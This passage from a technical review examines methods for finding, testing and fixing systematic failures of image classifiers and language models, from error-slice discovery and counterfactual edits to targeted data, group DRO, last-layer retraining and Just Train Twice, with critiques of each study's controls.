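3. Cluster the images, letting a statistical criterion choose the number of clusters.
4. Rank the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, so that large clusters with many errors come first.

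The table compares it with Spotlight, Domino and Barlow. Barlow applies a decision tree to the embeddings of an adversarially trained network. For the COCO results, the team planted failures in real photos and lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%.

| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
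| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

When a model had more slices, all four methods found a smaller share of them, often because they merged several slices into one group. Most methods also did worse on slices defined by many features. Benchmarks with a single planted failure per model may therefore overstate how well these methods work.

The results are weaker evidence about failures that nobody planted. Mislabelled training data make a model wrong on almost every picture in a slice, whereas natural error slices usually contain many correct answers. Natural failures may also differ in other ways. On COCO, the networks learned all the intended failures in only 65 of 90 cases. They probably had natural failures as well, so a group that matched no planted slice might have been a real failure, and the team could not calculate a false discovery rate.

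The ranking of methods may also change when people have to write the descriptions. PlaneSpot found more planted failures than Domino on both kinds of image, but in the study by Johnson and colleagues, people wrote correct descriptions more often with Domino. Domino's advantage narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis. The two studies also measured different things, because SpotCheck scores only the groups of images, and a group can be exactly right even if nobody can describe it.

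### Testing the cause with edited images

A large performance gap does not show whether the described content causes the errors. Stop signs in snow, for example, may also have lower contrast or be partly covered.

One way to find out is to change only the described content and leave everything else in the image alone. A control edit should change the image to a similar extent without adding that content. On the same set of images,

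effect = accuracy after the control edit − accuracy after the described edit

Suppose a car reads 90 of 100 stop signs. It reads 60 if we edit the images to cover part of each sign with snow, and 85 if we cover the same part with leaves. Of the 30-sign drop, 5 come from covering the sign and 25 from the snow itself. If leaves also lowered the number to 60, the problem would be covered signs in general.

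In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) ran a similar comparison with generated images. They used Imagen, a text-to-image model, to generate pictures from a plain caption such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and classified them with a ResNet-50. They then used a captioning model to describe the misclassified pictures, added individual phrases from these descriptions to the plain caption, generated new pictures, and measured the error rate again. They did not count confusions between closely related classes as errors.

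| Caption | All counted errors | Errors with a particular wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 0.00022% (snow leopard) |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | 0.0032% |
| Fly | 0.48% | 0.0014% (bee) |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 0.00047% (chainlink fence) |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% |

Adding the flower made the network nearly 500 times as likely to label the picture "bee". For each figure in the last column, the team generated pictures until 20 had received that wrong label. For plain pictures of flies, this took about 1.4 million pictures. Each rate is therefore somewhat uncertain, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

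Errors by the image generator are a more serious concern. For unambiguous prompts, it drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time, about twice the rate at which the model labeled flies on flowers as bees. Some of the pictures labeled as bees may really have shown bees, since bees are common in photos of flowers. The added phrase may also have changed the size or position of the fly.

Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with images from other sources. In DALL·E 2 images, the network labelled none of 30 plain flies as bees, compared with nine of 30 flies on flowers. In real photos from Google Image Search, the number rose from zero to two out of 30 for flies and from zero to four for crayfish. The differences in real photos are in the same direction, but they are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

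The absolute failure rates on generated pictures do not match those on real photos. On ImageNet's test images, the network failed on 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish, far more than on plain generated pictures, probably because the generator produces typical, easy examples. The search also missed a stronger cause of errors, Persian cats walking in snow, so the team had to write that caption itself. Those pictures led to errors 8.15% of the time, compared with 0.64% for Persian cats with a green background.

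### Editing the same photo

Two sets of generated pictures can differ in many ways besides the one being tested. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) instead edits existing photos. A captioning model describes each photo, and a language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the style. An image generator then redraws the photo to match the new caption, keeping the rest as similar as possible. Automatic checks remove edits that would change the correct label or that do not match the new caption.

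In one example, replacing the huskies in front of a dog sled with schnauzers made a ResNet-50 stop recognising the sled. The sled was still there, so the network seems to have relied on the breed of dog.

Redrawing a photo can damage it in ways that confuse a classifier. The team therefore also redrew every photo with its original caption. As another comparison, it replaced random words in the captions. The table gives the accuracy on 15 ImageNet classes that networks often recognise by their surroundings:

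| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNext | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Redrawn without an edit | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Random word changed | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| LANCE edit | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

Redrawing alone made almost no difference, but it also changes a photo much less than an edit does. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far one set of images is from another, was 13.6 for the redrawn photos, 51.6 for the random edits and 55.4 for the LANCE edits. The random edits are therefore the better control for damage caused by editing. Compared with them, the LANCE edits lowered ResNet-50's score by another 4.8 points but CLIP's by only 1.9. Much of CLIP's drop may thus have little to do with the particular content that LANCE changed.

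Some edits also removed the object the model was supposed to recognise. Changing a typewriter to a stapler, for example, removes the space bar. Fifteen people checked 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If that rate holds for the whole set, the other 5% could explain up to about 4 points of ResNet-50's drop of nearly 6 points.

These figures average over many kinds of edit, so they do not confirm any single description. To test whether the breed of dog matters, a developer would have to change the breed in many photos of dog sleds and compare the results with those of a control edit.

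### When an edit changes too much

An edit can identify a cause only if it changes nothing else that matters. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that making a person look old can also add glasses, depending on how the prompt is worded. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that one type of method can change hair colour, gender and makeup in a single edit. If the classifier's answer changes after such an edit, any of the three could be responsible.

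People or programs can filter out bad edits. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), annotators checked whether each edit to a photo of a face had changed the person's apparent sex as intended and left the other attributes the same.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) automates part of the check. A program marks the region that the edit should affect, then compares the colours, edges and structure of the two images. It accepts the edit only if enough has changed inside the region and little has changed outside it. This would catch an altered background, but probably not makeup added during an edit of the face, because the makeup is in the same region as the intended change.

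### Whether people can use a description

A correct description helps users only if they can tell when it applies. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants used examples to describe where an artificial model was unreliable. Only half did so accurately, and those who did performed significantly better with the model's help.

In the 2023 study, the team therefore gave people practice examples and written descriptions of where to rely on a model and where to ignore it. This training improved people's accuracy by 5.2% when they used an object detector to help them look for traffic lights in blurred photos. It had no effect when they used GPT-3.5-turbo to help them answer questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge.

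Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. They first checked whether the language model had any failures worth teaching. For a group of questions G, they calculate

coverage = errors in G / all errors

error ratio = errors in G / correct answers in G

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 30 of the 90 questions about fractions. For the fraction questions, the coverage is 30/200, or 15%, and the error ratio of wrong answers to right ones is 30/60, or 0.5. Stringham and colleagues treat a group as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three.

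Unlike the performance gap, the error ratio does not compare the group with other questions. GPT-3.5-turbo's error ratio exceeded the threshold in every mathematics subject of MMLU. Separate warnings about each subject would have given users little more information than a single warning not to rely on the model for mathematics.

The team then tested whether automatic methods could recover the known failures, using MMLU subjects and the school standards in MathCAMPS, a set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3-mini scored how well the best generated description matched each known one, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. Direct prompting means giving a language model all the wrong answers at once and asking what they have in common. IntegrAI (the method of Mozannar and colleagues) and Mapper graphs both group the questions by their embeddings before describing them.

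| Model and questions | Direct prompting | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 3.00 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 3.67 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 3.92 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 3.66 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics | 4.47 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 3.50 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

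Direct prompting often did better than clustering. Stringham and colleagues found that descriptions that scored 4 were usually detailed enough to teach, while those that scored 3 often left out something important. By that standard, IntegrAI's descriptions were too vague, which may partly explain why the earlier training failed. The score depends only on the best match for each known failure, so a method can add false descriptions without lowering its score.

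Stringham and colleagues also questioned how the earlier study measured success, because someone may correctly decide not to trust the model on a question and still not know the answer. They therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the model on each of 20 MMLU questions, taught them the descriptions from the earlier study, and asked again. Of the 20 people, 18 got better at predicting the model's errors, and the average improvement was large.

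This is weaker evidence than it seems. The participants saw the same 20 questions both times, and no control group repeated the test without being taught, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from thinking about the questions for longer. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the failure descriptions, so the training may have changed how much people trusted the model in general. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, whom the team recruited after a pilot with paid online workers produced many unusable answers.

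The descriptions sometimes made people worse at predicting errors. Accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, though it rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not clearly match.

The models are also old. The people in the study learned about GPT-3.5-turbo, and the newest model in the other tests was GPT-4o, from 2024. On MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups of problems above the threshold, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Users of a stronger model may have fewer descriptions to learn, but those descriptions may cover a smaller share of its mistakes.

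## Fixing the failure with targeted data

Once a developer has confirmed that a model also fails on new inputs that fit a description, they can use the description to choose training data. If the description is "white cats on grass", the developer could search a large collection for real photos that fit, generate new ones with an image generator, or correct the labels of the training photos that fit. The description keeps each job small. For example, if 500 of 10,000 training images fit it, someone has to recheck only those 500 labels.

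### Matching the data to the cause

If the content is rare in the training data, adding more examples of it gives the model what it lacked. For instance, the hip-fracture detector that missed cervical fractures probably needs more X-rays of them.

When a model relies on a spurious cue, adding examples that fit the failure description is only part of the fix. Suppose the description is "collapsed lungs without a chest drain", and the training set contains 1,000 images of collapsed lungs, 800 of them with a drain, and 1,000 of healthy lungs, 50 of them with a drain. The developer adds 600 images of collapsed lungs without a drain. A drain now appears in 50% of the collapsed-lung images but still in only 5% of the healthy ones, so the network can still lower its loss by treating the drain as a sign of illness. To remove the correlation, the developer would also have to add 900 images of healthy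 lungs with a drain, which the failure description does not cover. These could come from patients whose lung has re-expanded but who still have the tube.

Wrong labels need to be corrected, because new data labelled the same way would have similar errors. For example, if the process that labelled the bone X-rays in MURA were used on 1,000 more images of degenerative joint disease, about 400 of the new labels would be wrong.

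Sometimes no additional data will help, because the input does not contain the answer. Defuse generated some house numbers on which annotators could not agree, and more pictures of the same kind would not have settled which digit was correct. Jain and colleagues give a less convincing example. They added random noise to 10% of ImageNet's training images and half of its test images. A network trained on this set classified 48.9% of all test images correctly, but only 43.0% of the noisy ones. They expected that adding noisy images or giving more weight to the existing ones would not help, because they considered noisy images harder rather than underrepresented. They did not test this, and noisy images were five times as common in the test set as in the training set, so adding more might well have helped.

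### Selecting real images

Jain and colleagues tested whether their linear classifier, which separates a model's mistakes from its correct answers, can also choose new training images. They used CIFAR-100 with one depleted subclass in each of the twenty broad classes:

1. Train a network on the depleted training set, which comes from 40% of the usual training images.
2. Train the linear classifier on the network's results for another 20%.
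3. From the remaining 40%, add the 100 images per broad class that the linear classifier rates as most likely to be mistakes, and retrain.

For comparison, they added 100 images per class chosen at random, or 100 chosen by the network's confidence, a common way to select data by uncertainty. Selecting images with the linear classifier improved accuracy on the depleted subclasses more than either alternative. Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.2% with random images, 71.6% with selection by confidence and 72.0% with the linear classifier. Two thirds of the overall gain came from having more data of any kind, and the targeting mattered mainly for the depleted subclasses.

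The linear classifier scores each image's embedding directly, so this selection did not use words. The experiment gave a similar result on CIFAR-10, where the team used captions only to pick the test images. The team did not try the simplest alternative, training on the known mistakes. If the network was about as accurate on the 10,000 images used to train the linear classifier as on the test set, it misclassified roughly 3,000 of them, more than the 2,000 images the team added. However, training on those mistakes would have required a new set of images for finding errors.

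HiBug2 uses descriptions to select images. It assigns attribute values to every image in a new collection, then takes the images that match the slices where the model performs worst. Chen and colleagues compared it with its predecessor, HiBug, and with random selection, adding the same number of images with each method. The classifier's score is its accuracy, and the other two scores are forms of average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true targets it finds.

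| Task and model | Images added | Before | Random | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of bear, ResNet18 | 500 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Human poses, RTMPose-Tiny | 1,241 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Cars and pedestrians, RTMDet-X | 500 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

The percentage improvements that Chen and colleagues report are relative, so their 7.6% for bears corresponds to 5.9 percentage points. Adding random images was enough to gain 3.7 of those points. One likely reason is that the classifier was originally trained on ImageNet, while the test images and the added images came from web searches, so any added images made the training data more like the test data.

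The bear test also had only 250 images. HiBug2's lead over random selection is five or six images, and its lead over HiBug is about two. The team averaged over five training runs, which reduces the random variation from training but not from the small test set.

Targeting made the largest difference for cars and pedestrians, where random images barely helped. This is surprising if the scenes on which detectors fail are inherently difficult, as Chen and colleagues concluded. The improvement suggests that a detector can still learn from more examples of these scenes, so a developer should not assume a slice can't be fixed just because every model does badly on it.

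HiBug and HiBug2 used the same selection rule with different attributes, so HiBug2's small lead is some evidence that better descriptions select better images. The comparison does not include selection by uncertainty, which needs no description. That method also did better than random selection in the CIFAR-100 experiment, so beating random selection is not enough to show that the descriptions helped.

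Descriptions have a practical advantage over a list of failed examples when the new images have no labels. Nobody can tell which of those images the model gets wrong without labelling them, but a program can find the ones that match a description such as "white teddy bear, sitting" and send only those to the annotators.

### Side effects of a narrow repair

Chen and colleagues used that very slice to test what happens when a developer fixes one failure on its own. They fine-tuned the bear classifier, meaning that they continued its training, for 20 passes over just 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy changed as follows:

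| Validation images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Error slices that share one of the two attributes | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Error slices that share neither | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The gain on related slices supports the team's view that many error slices overlap and come from one weakness. The drop on unrelated slices is probably due to overfitting to the 20 images, as the team suggests. All 20 had the same correct answer, so the classifier could also have lowered its training loss by predicting "teddy bear" more often. Fine-tuning on 20 images of other teddy bears would have shown how much of the improvement depended on the colour and pose. The figures for the repaired slice may also be based on very few images, since 8 and then 14 correct answers out of 16 would give exactly these percentages.

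Gao and colleagues avoided this damage when they fine-tuned a classifier on images that people had found with AdaVision. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on new images of the same kinds and on datasets that differ from ImageNet, without lowering accuracy on ImageNet. The AdaVision images covered many topics, which probably made it harder for the classifier to overfit to any one of them. AdaVision's search uses both written descriptions and failed examples, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

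### Generating images from a caption

A developer without a suitable image collection can generate images by using the description as a prompt. Jain and colleagues did this for a network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each of the ten classes, they gave Stable Diffusion the caption their method had linked most strongly to errors, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", and generated 100 images. They added these 1,000 images to the original training data and retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal features into a label.

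They repeated the procedure with two other kinds of caption. Generic captions, such as "a photo of a cat", controlled for the effect of adding 100 generated images per class and training for longer. Images generated from the hard captions improved accuracy on the hard test images more than images from the generic captions did, so their specific content mattered.

Easy captions, such as "a photo of a cat inside", describe content that the network already handles well. Images from these captions improved accuracy on easy test images no more than generic images did. This supports the idea that images from hard captions help because they address the network's weaknesses, not just because they resemble the test images. However, accuracy on the easy test images was already high, which left less room for improvement.

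All three sets of generated images slightly reduced accuracy on the whole test set, from 79.1% to 78.5% with easy captions, 78.4% with generic ones and 77.8% with hard ones. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the model got about 130 fewer right with hard captions and about 70 fewer with generic ones. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how often the hard content will appear in use and how serious errors on it are.

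CIFAR-10 has no labels for white cats on grass, so the team tested the repair on the cat images closest to the caption in CLIP's embedding space. The team had also used a CLIP embedding space to find the direction of failure and choose the caption, and Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with CLIP's text network. If CLIP doesn't distinguish white cats on grass from, say, pale animals on any plain background, the caption, the training images and the test images could all have the same error. The improvement would still be real, because the class labels do not come from CLIP, but it might be an improvement on pale animals. The team checked that the nearest images looked right, but labelling the fur colour and background of a few hundred cats by hand would be a stronger test. The CIFAR-100 experiment does not have this problem, because the dataset records each image's subclass.

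The caption may be unnecessary. Jain and colleagues also used another generator that accepts a CLIP embedding instead of a prompt. They started from the embedding of "a photo of a cat" and rotated it slightly towards the direction of failure. This produced images of white cats on grass. Across the ten classes, the network did worse on images made this way than on images generated from the generic captions. Retraining on these images would have shown whether the words contribute anything beyond the direction. Jain and colleagues left that for later because generators of this type were either closed to the public or trained on less data.

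### Writing new questions for a language model

For language models, a description of a weakness can guide the writing of new exercises. Zeng and colleagues tested this with EvalTree's weakness profiles for two models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the mathematics problems in MATH and DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming tasks:

1. List the skills on which the model's accuracy is significantly below 40%. This gave nine weaknesses in mathematics and five in programming.
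2. For each new exercise, pick one of these weaknesses at random. Show its description to GPT-4o mini with five benchmark questions from the same group, and ask for a question that tests the skill without copying the examples.
3. Have GPT-4o mini answer the new question, and use the pair as training data.

Each model trained on 128 such pairs, with five repetitions. For comparison, the team produced 128 pairs from a general description, such as "general mathematical reasoning" followed by a list of subjects, and another 128 from the weaknesses that TextDiff and QualEval had identified. EvalTree's data led to the highest accuracy on both benchmarks. On MATH, the gain was 2.5 times as large as with the general description. The size of the gain can't be determined from that ratio, which would be the same for 5 points against 2 or for 0.5 against 0.2.

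For the exercises based on weaknesses, GPT-4o mini received a specific description and example questions from the weak group, neither of which it received for the general exercises. The examples alone may have been enough. Showing GPT-4o mini the same examples with the general description would separate the effect of the examples from that of the specific description.

Zeng and colleagues also trained the models on 128 questions from the part of the benchmark used to find the weaknesses. Models trained on EvalTree's exercises did slightly better, which is impressive because the sampled questions came from the same source as the test. But the sample included questions that the model could already answer. Training only on questions it had failed would have been a fairer comparison, and the team already had such questions from scoring the model on 4,000 MATH problems to build the profile.

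The quality of GPT-4o mini's answers limits what a model can learn from such exercises. GPT-4o mini failed about half of the MATH problems that combine geometry with trigonometry, and the procedure does not check its answers to the new questions. A considerable share of the solutions may therefore be wrong in the areas where the weaker model most needs help. A developer could reduce this problem by using a stronger model to write the solutions or by keeping only answers that a program can verify.

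### Retraining on an auditor's findings

AuditDM trains an auditor to write questions on which a vision-language model disagrees with others, and uses its findings as training data without describing them first. Liu and colleagues used it to retrain PaliGemma2-3B separately for eight tasks. The auditor produced one new pair of image and question for each original training example, so the training set doubled before filtering. Accuracy on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, rose from 76.0% to 85.3%, slightly above the 84.6% of the 28B version trained on the original data. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 63.8% on questions about charts, and from 84.8% to 86.7% on VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photos. The comparison models without auditor data trained on only the original examples, so these results do not show whether an equal number of ordinary generated questions would have helped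 as much.

The experiment with Gemma3-4B has a better control. The team collected 1.3 million images and repeated a cycle of finding failures and training on them:

1. Train an auditor against the current model.
2. Use several saved versions of the auditor to generate new questions and images, with the answers of a group of other models as labels.
3. Fine-tune the model on the results, then return to step 1 with the improved model.

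They ran two rounds. They also trained Gemma3-4B on the same images without AuditDM. The table shows the scores on eight tests of image understanding:

| Test | Original model | Same images, no AuditDM | AuditDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 67.6 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| MMTBench | 53.2 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| SEED-Bench | 65.7 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| MMMU | 39.6 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| MMStar | 46.1 | 45.6 | 52.4 |
| RealWorldQA | 54.5 | 56.3 | 61.4 |
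| POPE | 85.1 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| MME (on a different scale) | 1,376.0 | 1,321.6 | 1,450.3 |

Excluding MME, the average gain was 0.9 points with the same images alone and 5.6 points with AuditDM, so the images explain little of the improvement. The score on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not there, hardly changed. The scores were measured after both rounds, so they do not show how much the second one added. Liu and colleagues saw further gains from additional rounds in preliminary experiments but stopped at two because of the compute required. Generating the data for Gemma3-4B took about five days on eight H100 processors.

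Finding failures may explain less of the gain than it seems. Other models, including members of the PaliGemma2 and Qwen2.5-VL families, provided the labels, so Gemma3-4B may have improved by learning from their answers, regardless of which questions were asked. Some of the training questions also came from an auditor that had not yet been trained to look for failures. Training Gemma3-4B on the same number of questions from only that untrained auditor, labeled by the same models, and comparing the results would show how much the search for failures contributes. Some of the labels are also doubtful, since nearly a fifth of the disagreements the team checked by hand were not real errors.

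The repair did not require descriptions of the failures. Liu and colleagues sorted PaliGemma2's failures into named categories, such as clock reading, to compare models, but they used the individual questions and images for retraining. The categories could also help a developer decide whether a model is ready for a particular use, or notice that the auditor has missed a kind of question that matters to customers.

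### Real or generated data

Liu and colleagues also measured which of the auditor's outputs were most useful. They retrained PaliGemma2-3B at a lower image resolution on new questions about existing images, on edited images, or on entirely new images. A dash means that performance fell as the amount of generated data grew.

| Training data | GQA (everyday photos) | AI2D (diagrams) | RefCOCO (locating objects) |
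|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 66.2 | 74.7 | 73.4 |
| New questions | 68.5 | 78.2 | – |
| Edited images | 67.2 | 76.3 | 74.6 |
| New images | 66.9 | – | – |
| Best combination | 69.8 | 79.4 | 74.6 |

New images helped least, even though the auditor found more varied weaknesses with them than with edited ones. The team suspects that new images contain more of the generator's style and mistakes. The generator was also poor at drawing accurate diagrams. When the task is to locate an object, the correct answer is a position, so the existing labels no longer apply if the object moves. Edited images worked for this task because the team discarded any edits that would have moved the object.

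Experiments by Jain and colleagues point in the same direction. Adding 100 real images per class raised overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.4 points, while adding 100 generated images per class lowered it on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 points. This is not a direct comparison, because the datasets differed and the team retrained only the last layer when using the generated images. Using generated data seems to do less harm with text, since EvalTree's generated exercises worked at least as well as real benchmark questions.

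When developers use CLIP to retrieve real images, it tends to rank clear, typical views highest, as with the broccoli images in the study by Johnson and colleagues. A developer who adds the top results may therefore be adding examples that the model already handles. It would help to run the model on the results and keep more of those it gets wrong, which would also combine the description with the failed examples.

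Generated images are least dependable for rare content, which is often what the classifier needs more examples of. Stable Diffusion, for example, tended to draw rare things badly in the FailureAtlas tests. An image generator may also reproduce a spurious cue. If most of the collapsed lungs in its training data had a chest drain, it may draw one even when the prompt excludes it. Training the classifier on such images without checking them would strengthen the correlation that caused the failure.

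## Fixing the failure by changing the training objective or the model

A developer who cannot get suitable new images can still change how the model learns from the existing ones. The developer can use the description to find the images the model is likely to get wrong, and give them more influence in training.

### From a description to a group label

Each combination of a class and a value of the attribute in a description defines a group of data. For "collapsed lungs without a chest drain", the groups are collapsed and healthy lungs, each with and without a drain. The 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds form four groups: 3,498 land birds on land, 1,057 water birds on water, 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

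Either a person or a program can assign the attribute. LADDER (Ghosh et al.), which tests hypotheses drawn from text, reuses its scores to assign it. The method treats the similarity between an image and a hypothesis's test sentences as a logit, converts it to a probability, and labels the attribute as present if the probability exceeds 0.5. A probability above 0.5 corresponds to a similarity above zero, so the labels depend on how the scores are centred. Checking a sample by hand would be sensible.

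### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. In group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the program instead minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of [ average loss of model θ on the training examples in g ]

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gave an efficient procedure for large networks. The procedure keeps a weight for every group. It multiplies each weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model, counting each example in proportion to its group's weight.

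Suppose 80% of the collapsed lungs have a drain, with an average loss of 0.2, and 20% have none, with an average loss of 1.0. Both groups start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 0.5. Group DRO multiplies the weights by exp(0.1) = 1.105 and exp(0.5) = 1.649, then rescales them to 0.40 and 0.60. Suppose a change to the model would raise the first group's loss to 0.32 and lower the second's to 0.6. Ordinary training would not make this change, because it raises the average loss from 0.36 to 0.376. Group DRO would, because the loss under the new weights falls from 0.68 to 0.49. The second group would still have the higher loss, so its weight would rise to 0.63 in the next step.

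Group DRO has little effect if the network can memorise its training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and no group stands out as the worst. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were the rare group. Ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on test photos. Sagawa and colleagues then penalised large weights a thousand times more heavily than usual, which prevented memorisation. With this penalty, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%. Stopping the training early had a similar effect.

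Small groups are also easier to overfit, so the team tried adding C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 water birds on land and 0.03 for the largest group. On Waterbirds, the extra term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler alternative is to sample all groups equally often. This reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, close to group DRO's 91.4%. On MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, it reached only 64.8%, below both group DRO (77.7%) and ordinary training (66.4%). Equal sampling does not account for some groups being harder to learn than others.

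### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network, which may be unnecessary. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on the usual Waterbirds pictures, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. Replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey raised this to 93.7%. For a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background, the same change raised it from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

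The last layer sets these weights, so they retrain only that layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Take held-out images with group labels. Keep all those in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
3. Discard the last layer and train a new one on these images, with a penalty that encourages it to set the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

They repeat the third step with ten balanced samples and average the results. On Waterbirds, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO, and it used no group labels for the training set. Retraining the last layer on 1.2 million images takes minutes on a single GPU once the program has computed their embeddings.

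Retraining only the last layer cannot add features that the network never learned. In one test, each image showed a handwritten digit above a car or truck, and the digit matched the correct label in every training image. The new last layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks, but it could when the digit matched the label in only 99% of training images.

Retraining the last layer also had a limited effect on ImageNet networks, which tend to rely on texture more than shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

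Retraining can also move the errors to another group. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to photos of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but none of the malignant ones did, so the team pasted patches into some malignant images to create the missing group.

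| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

After retraining, the network finds many more cancers, but its false alarm rate on benign lesions without a patch has risen from 5.7% to 22.3%. Le and colleagues still count malignant lesions without a patch as the worst group, which gives a gain of 21 points. By the usual definition, the worst group is now benign lesions without a patch, and the gain is 13 points.

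### Just Train Twice, without a description

A developer can skip the description and use the model's own mistakes. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, rely on the observation that a network usually learns an easy spurious cue early:

1. Train a network for a limited number of passes and record which training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a second network on the same data, repeating each of those examples λ times.

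Stopping the first network early matters because a fully trained one might make no mistakes on its training data. The table compares the methods using figures that Kirichenko and colleagues compiled:

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
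| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

The first network misclassified 87.5% of the water birds on land in Waterbirds, but these made up only 19% of its mistakes. More than half of its mistakes were water birds on water, where the background indicates the correct class. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network missed these because water birds are rare in general. Repeating these images was still useful, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% when they were not repeated.

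The team also replaced every misclassified picture with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.7% to 86.0%. On this dataset, accuracy therefore depended on how many pictures from each group the program repeated, not on which ones. A good description could have provided the same information.

Skipping the description means nobody has to know the cue or label it in the training set. The method may even correct a failure nobody has thought of. But the developer does not learn what the second network has stopped relying on, and cannot tell users where the first one was unsafe. The method can also amplify wrong labels. In the bone X-rays where many diseased joints were labeled "normal", the first network's "mistakes" would include some correct answers, and the second network would be trained on those wrong labels even more often.

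The method still needs some group labels to choose λ and the length of the first training run. Choosing these settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. A small number of labels may be enough, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation pictures. With half as many, it reached only 76.0%.

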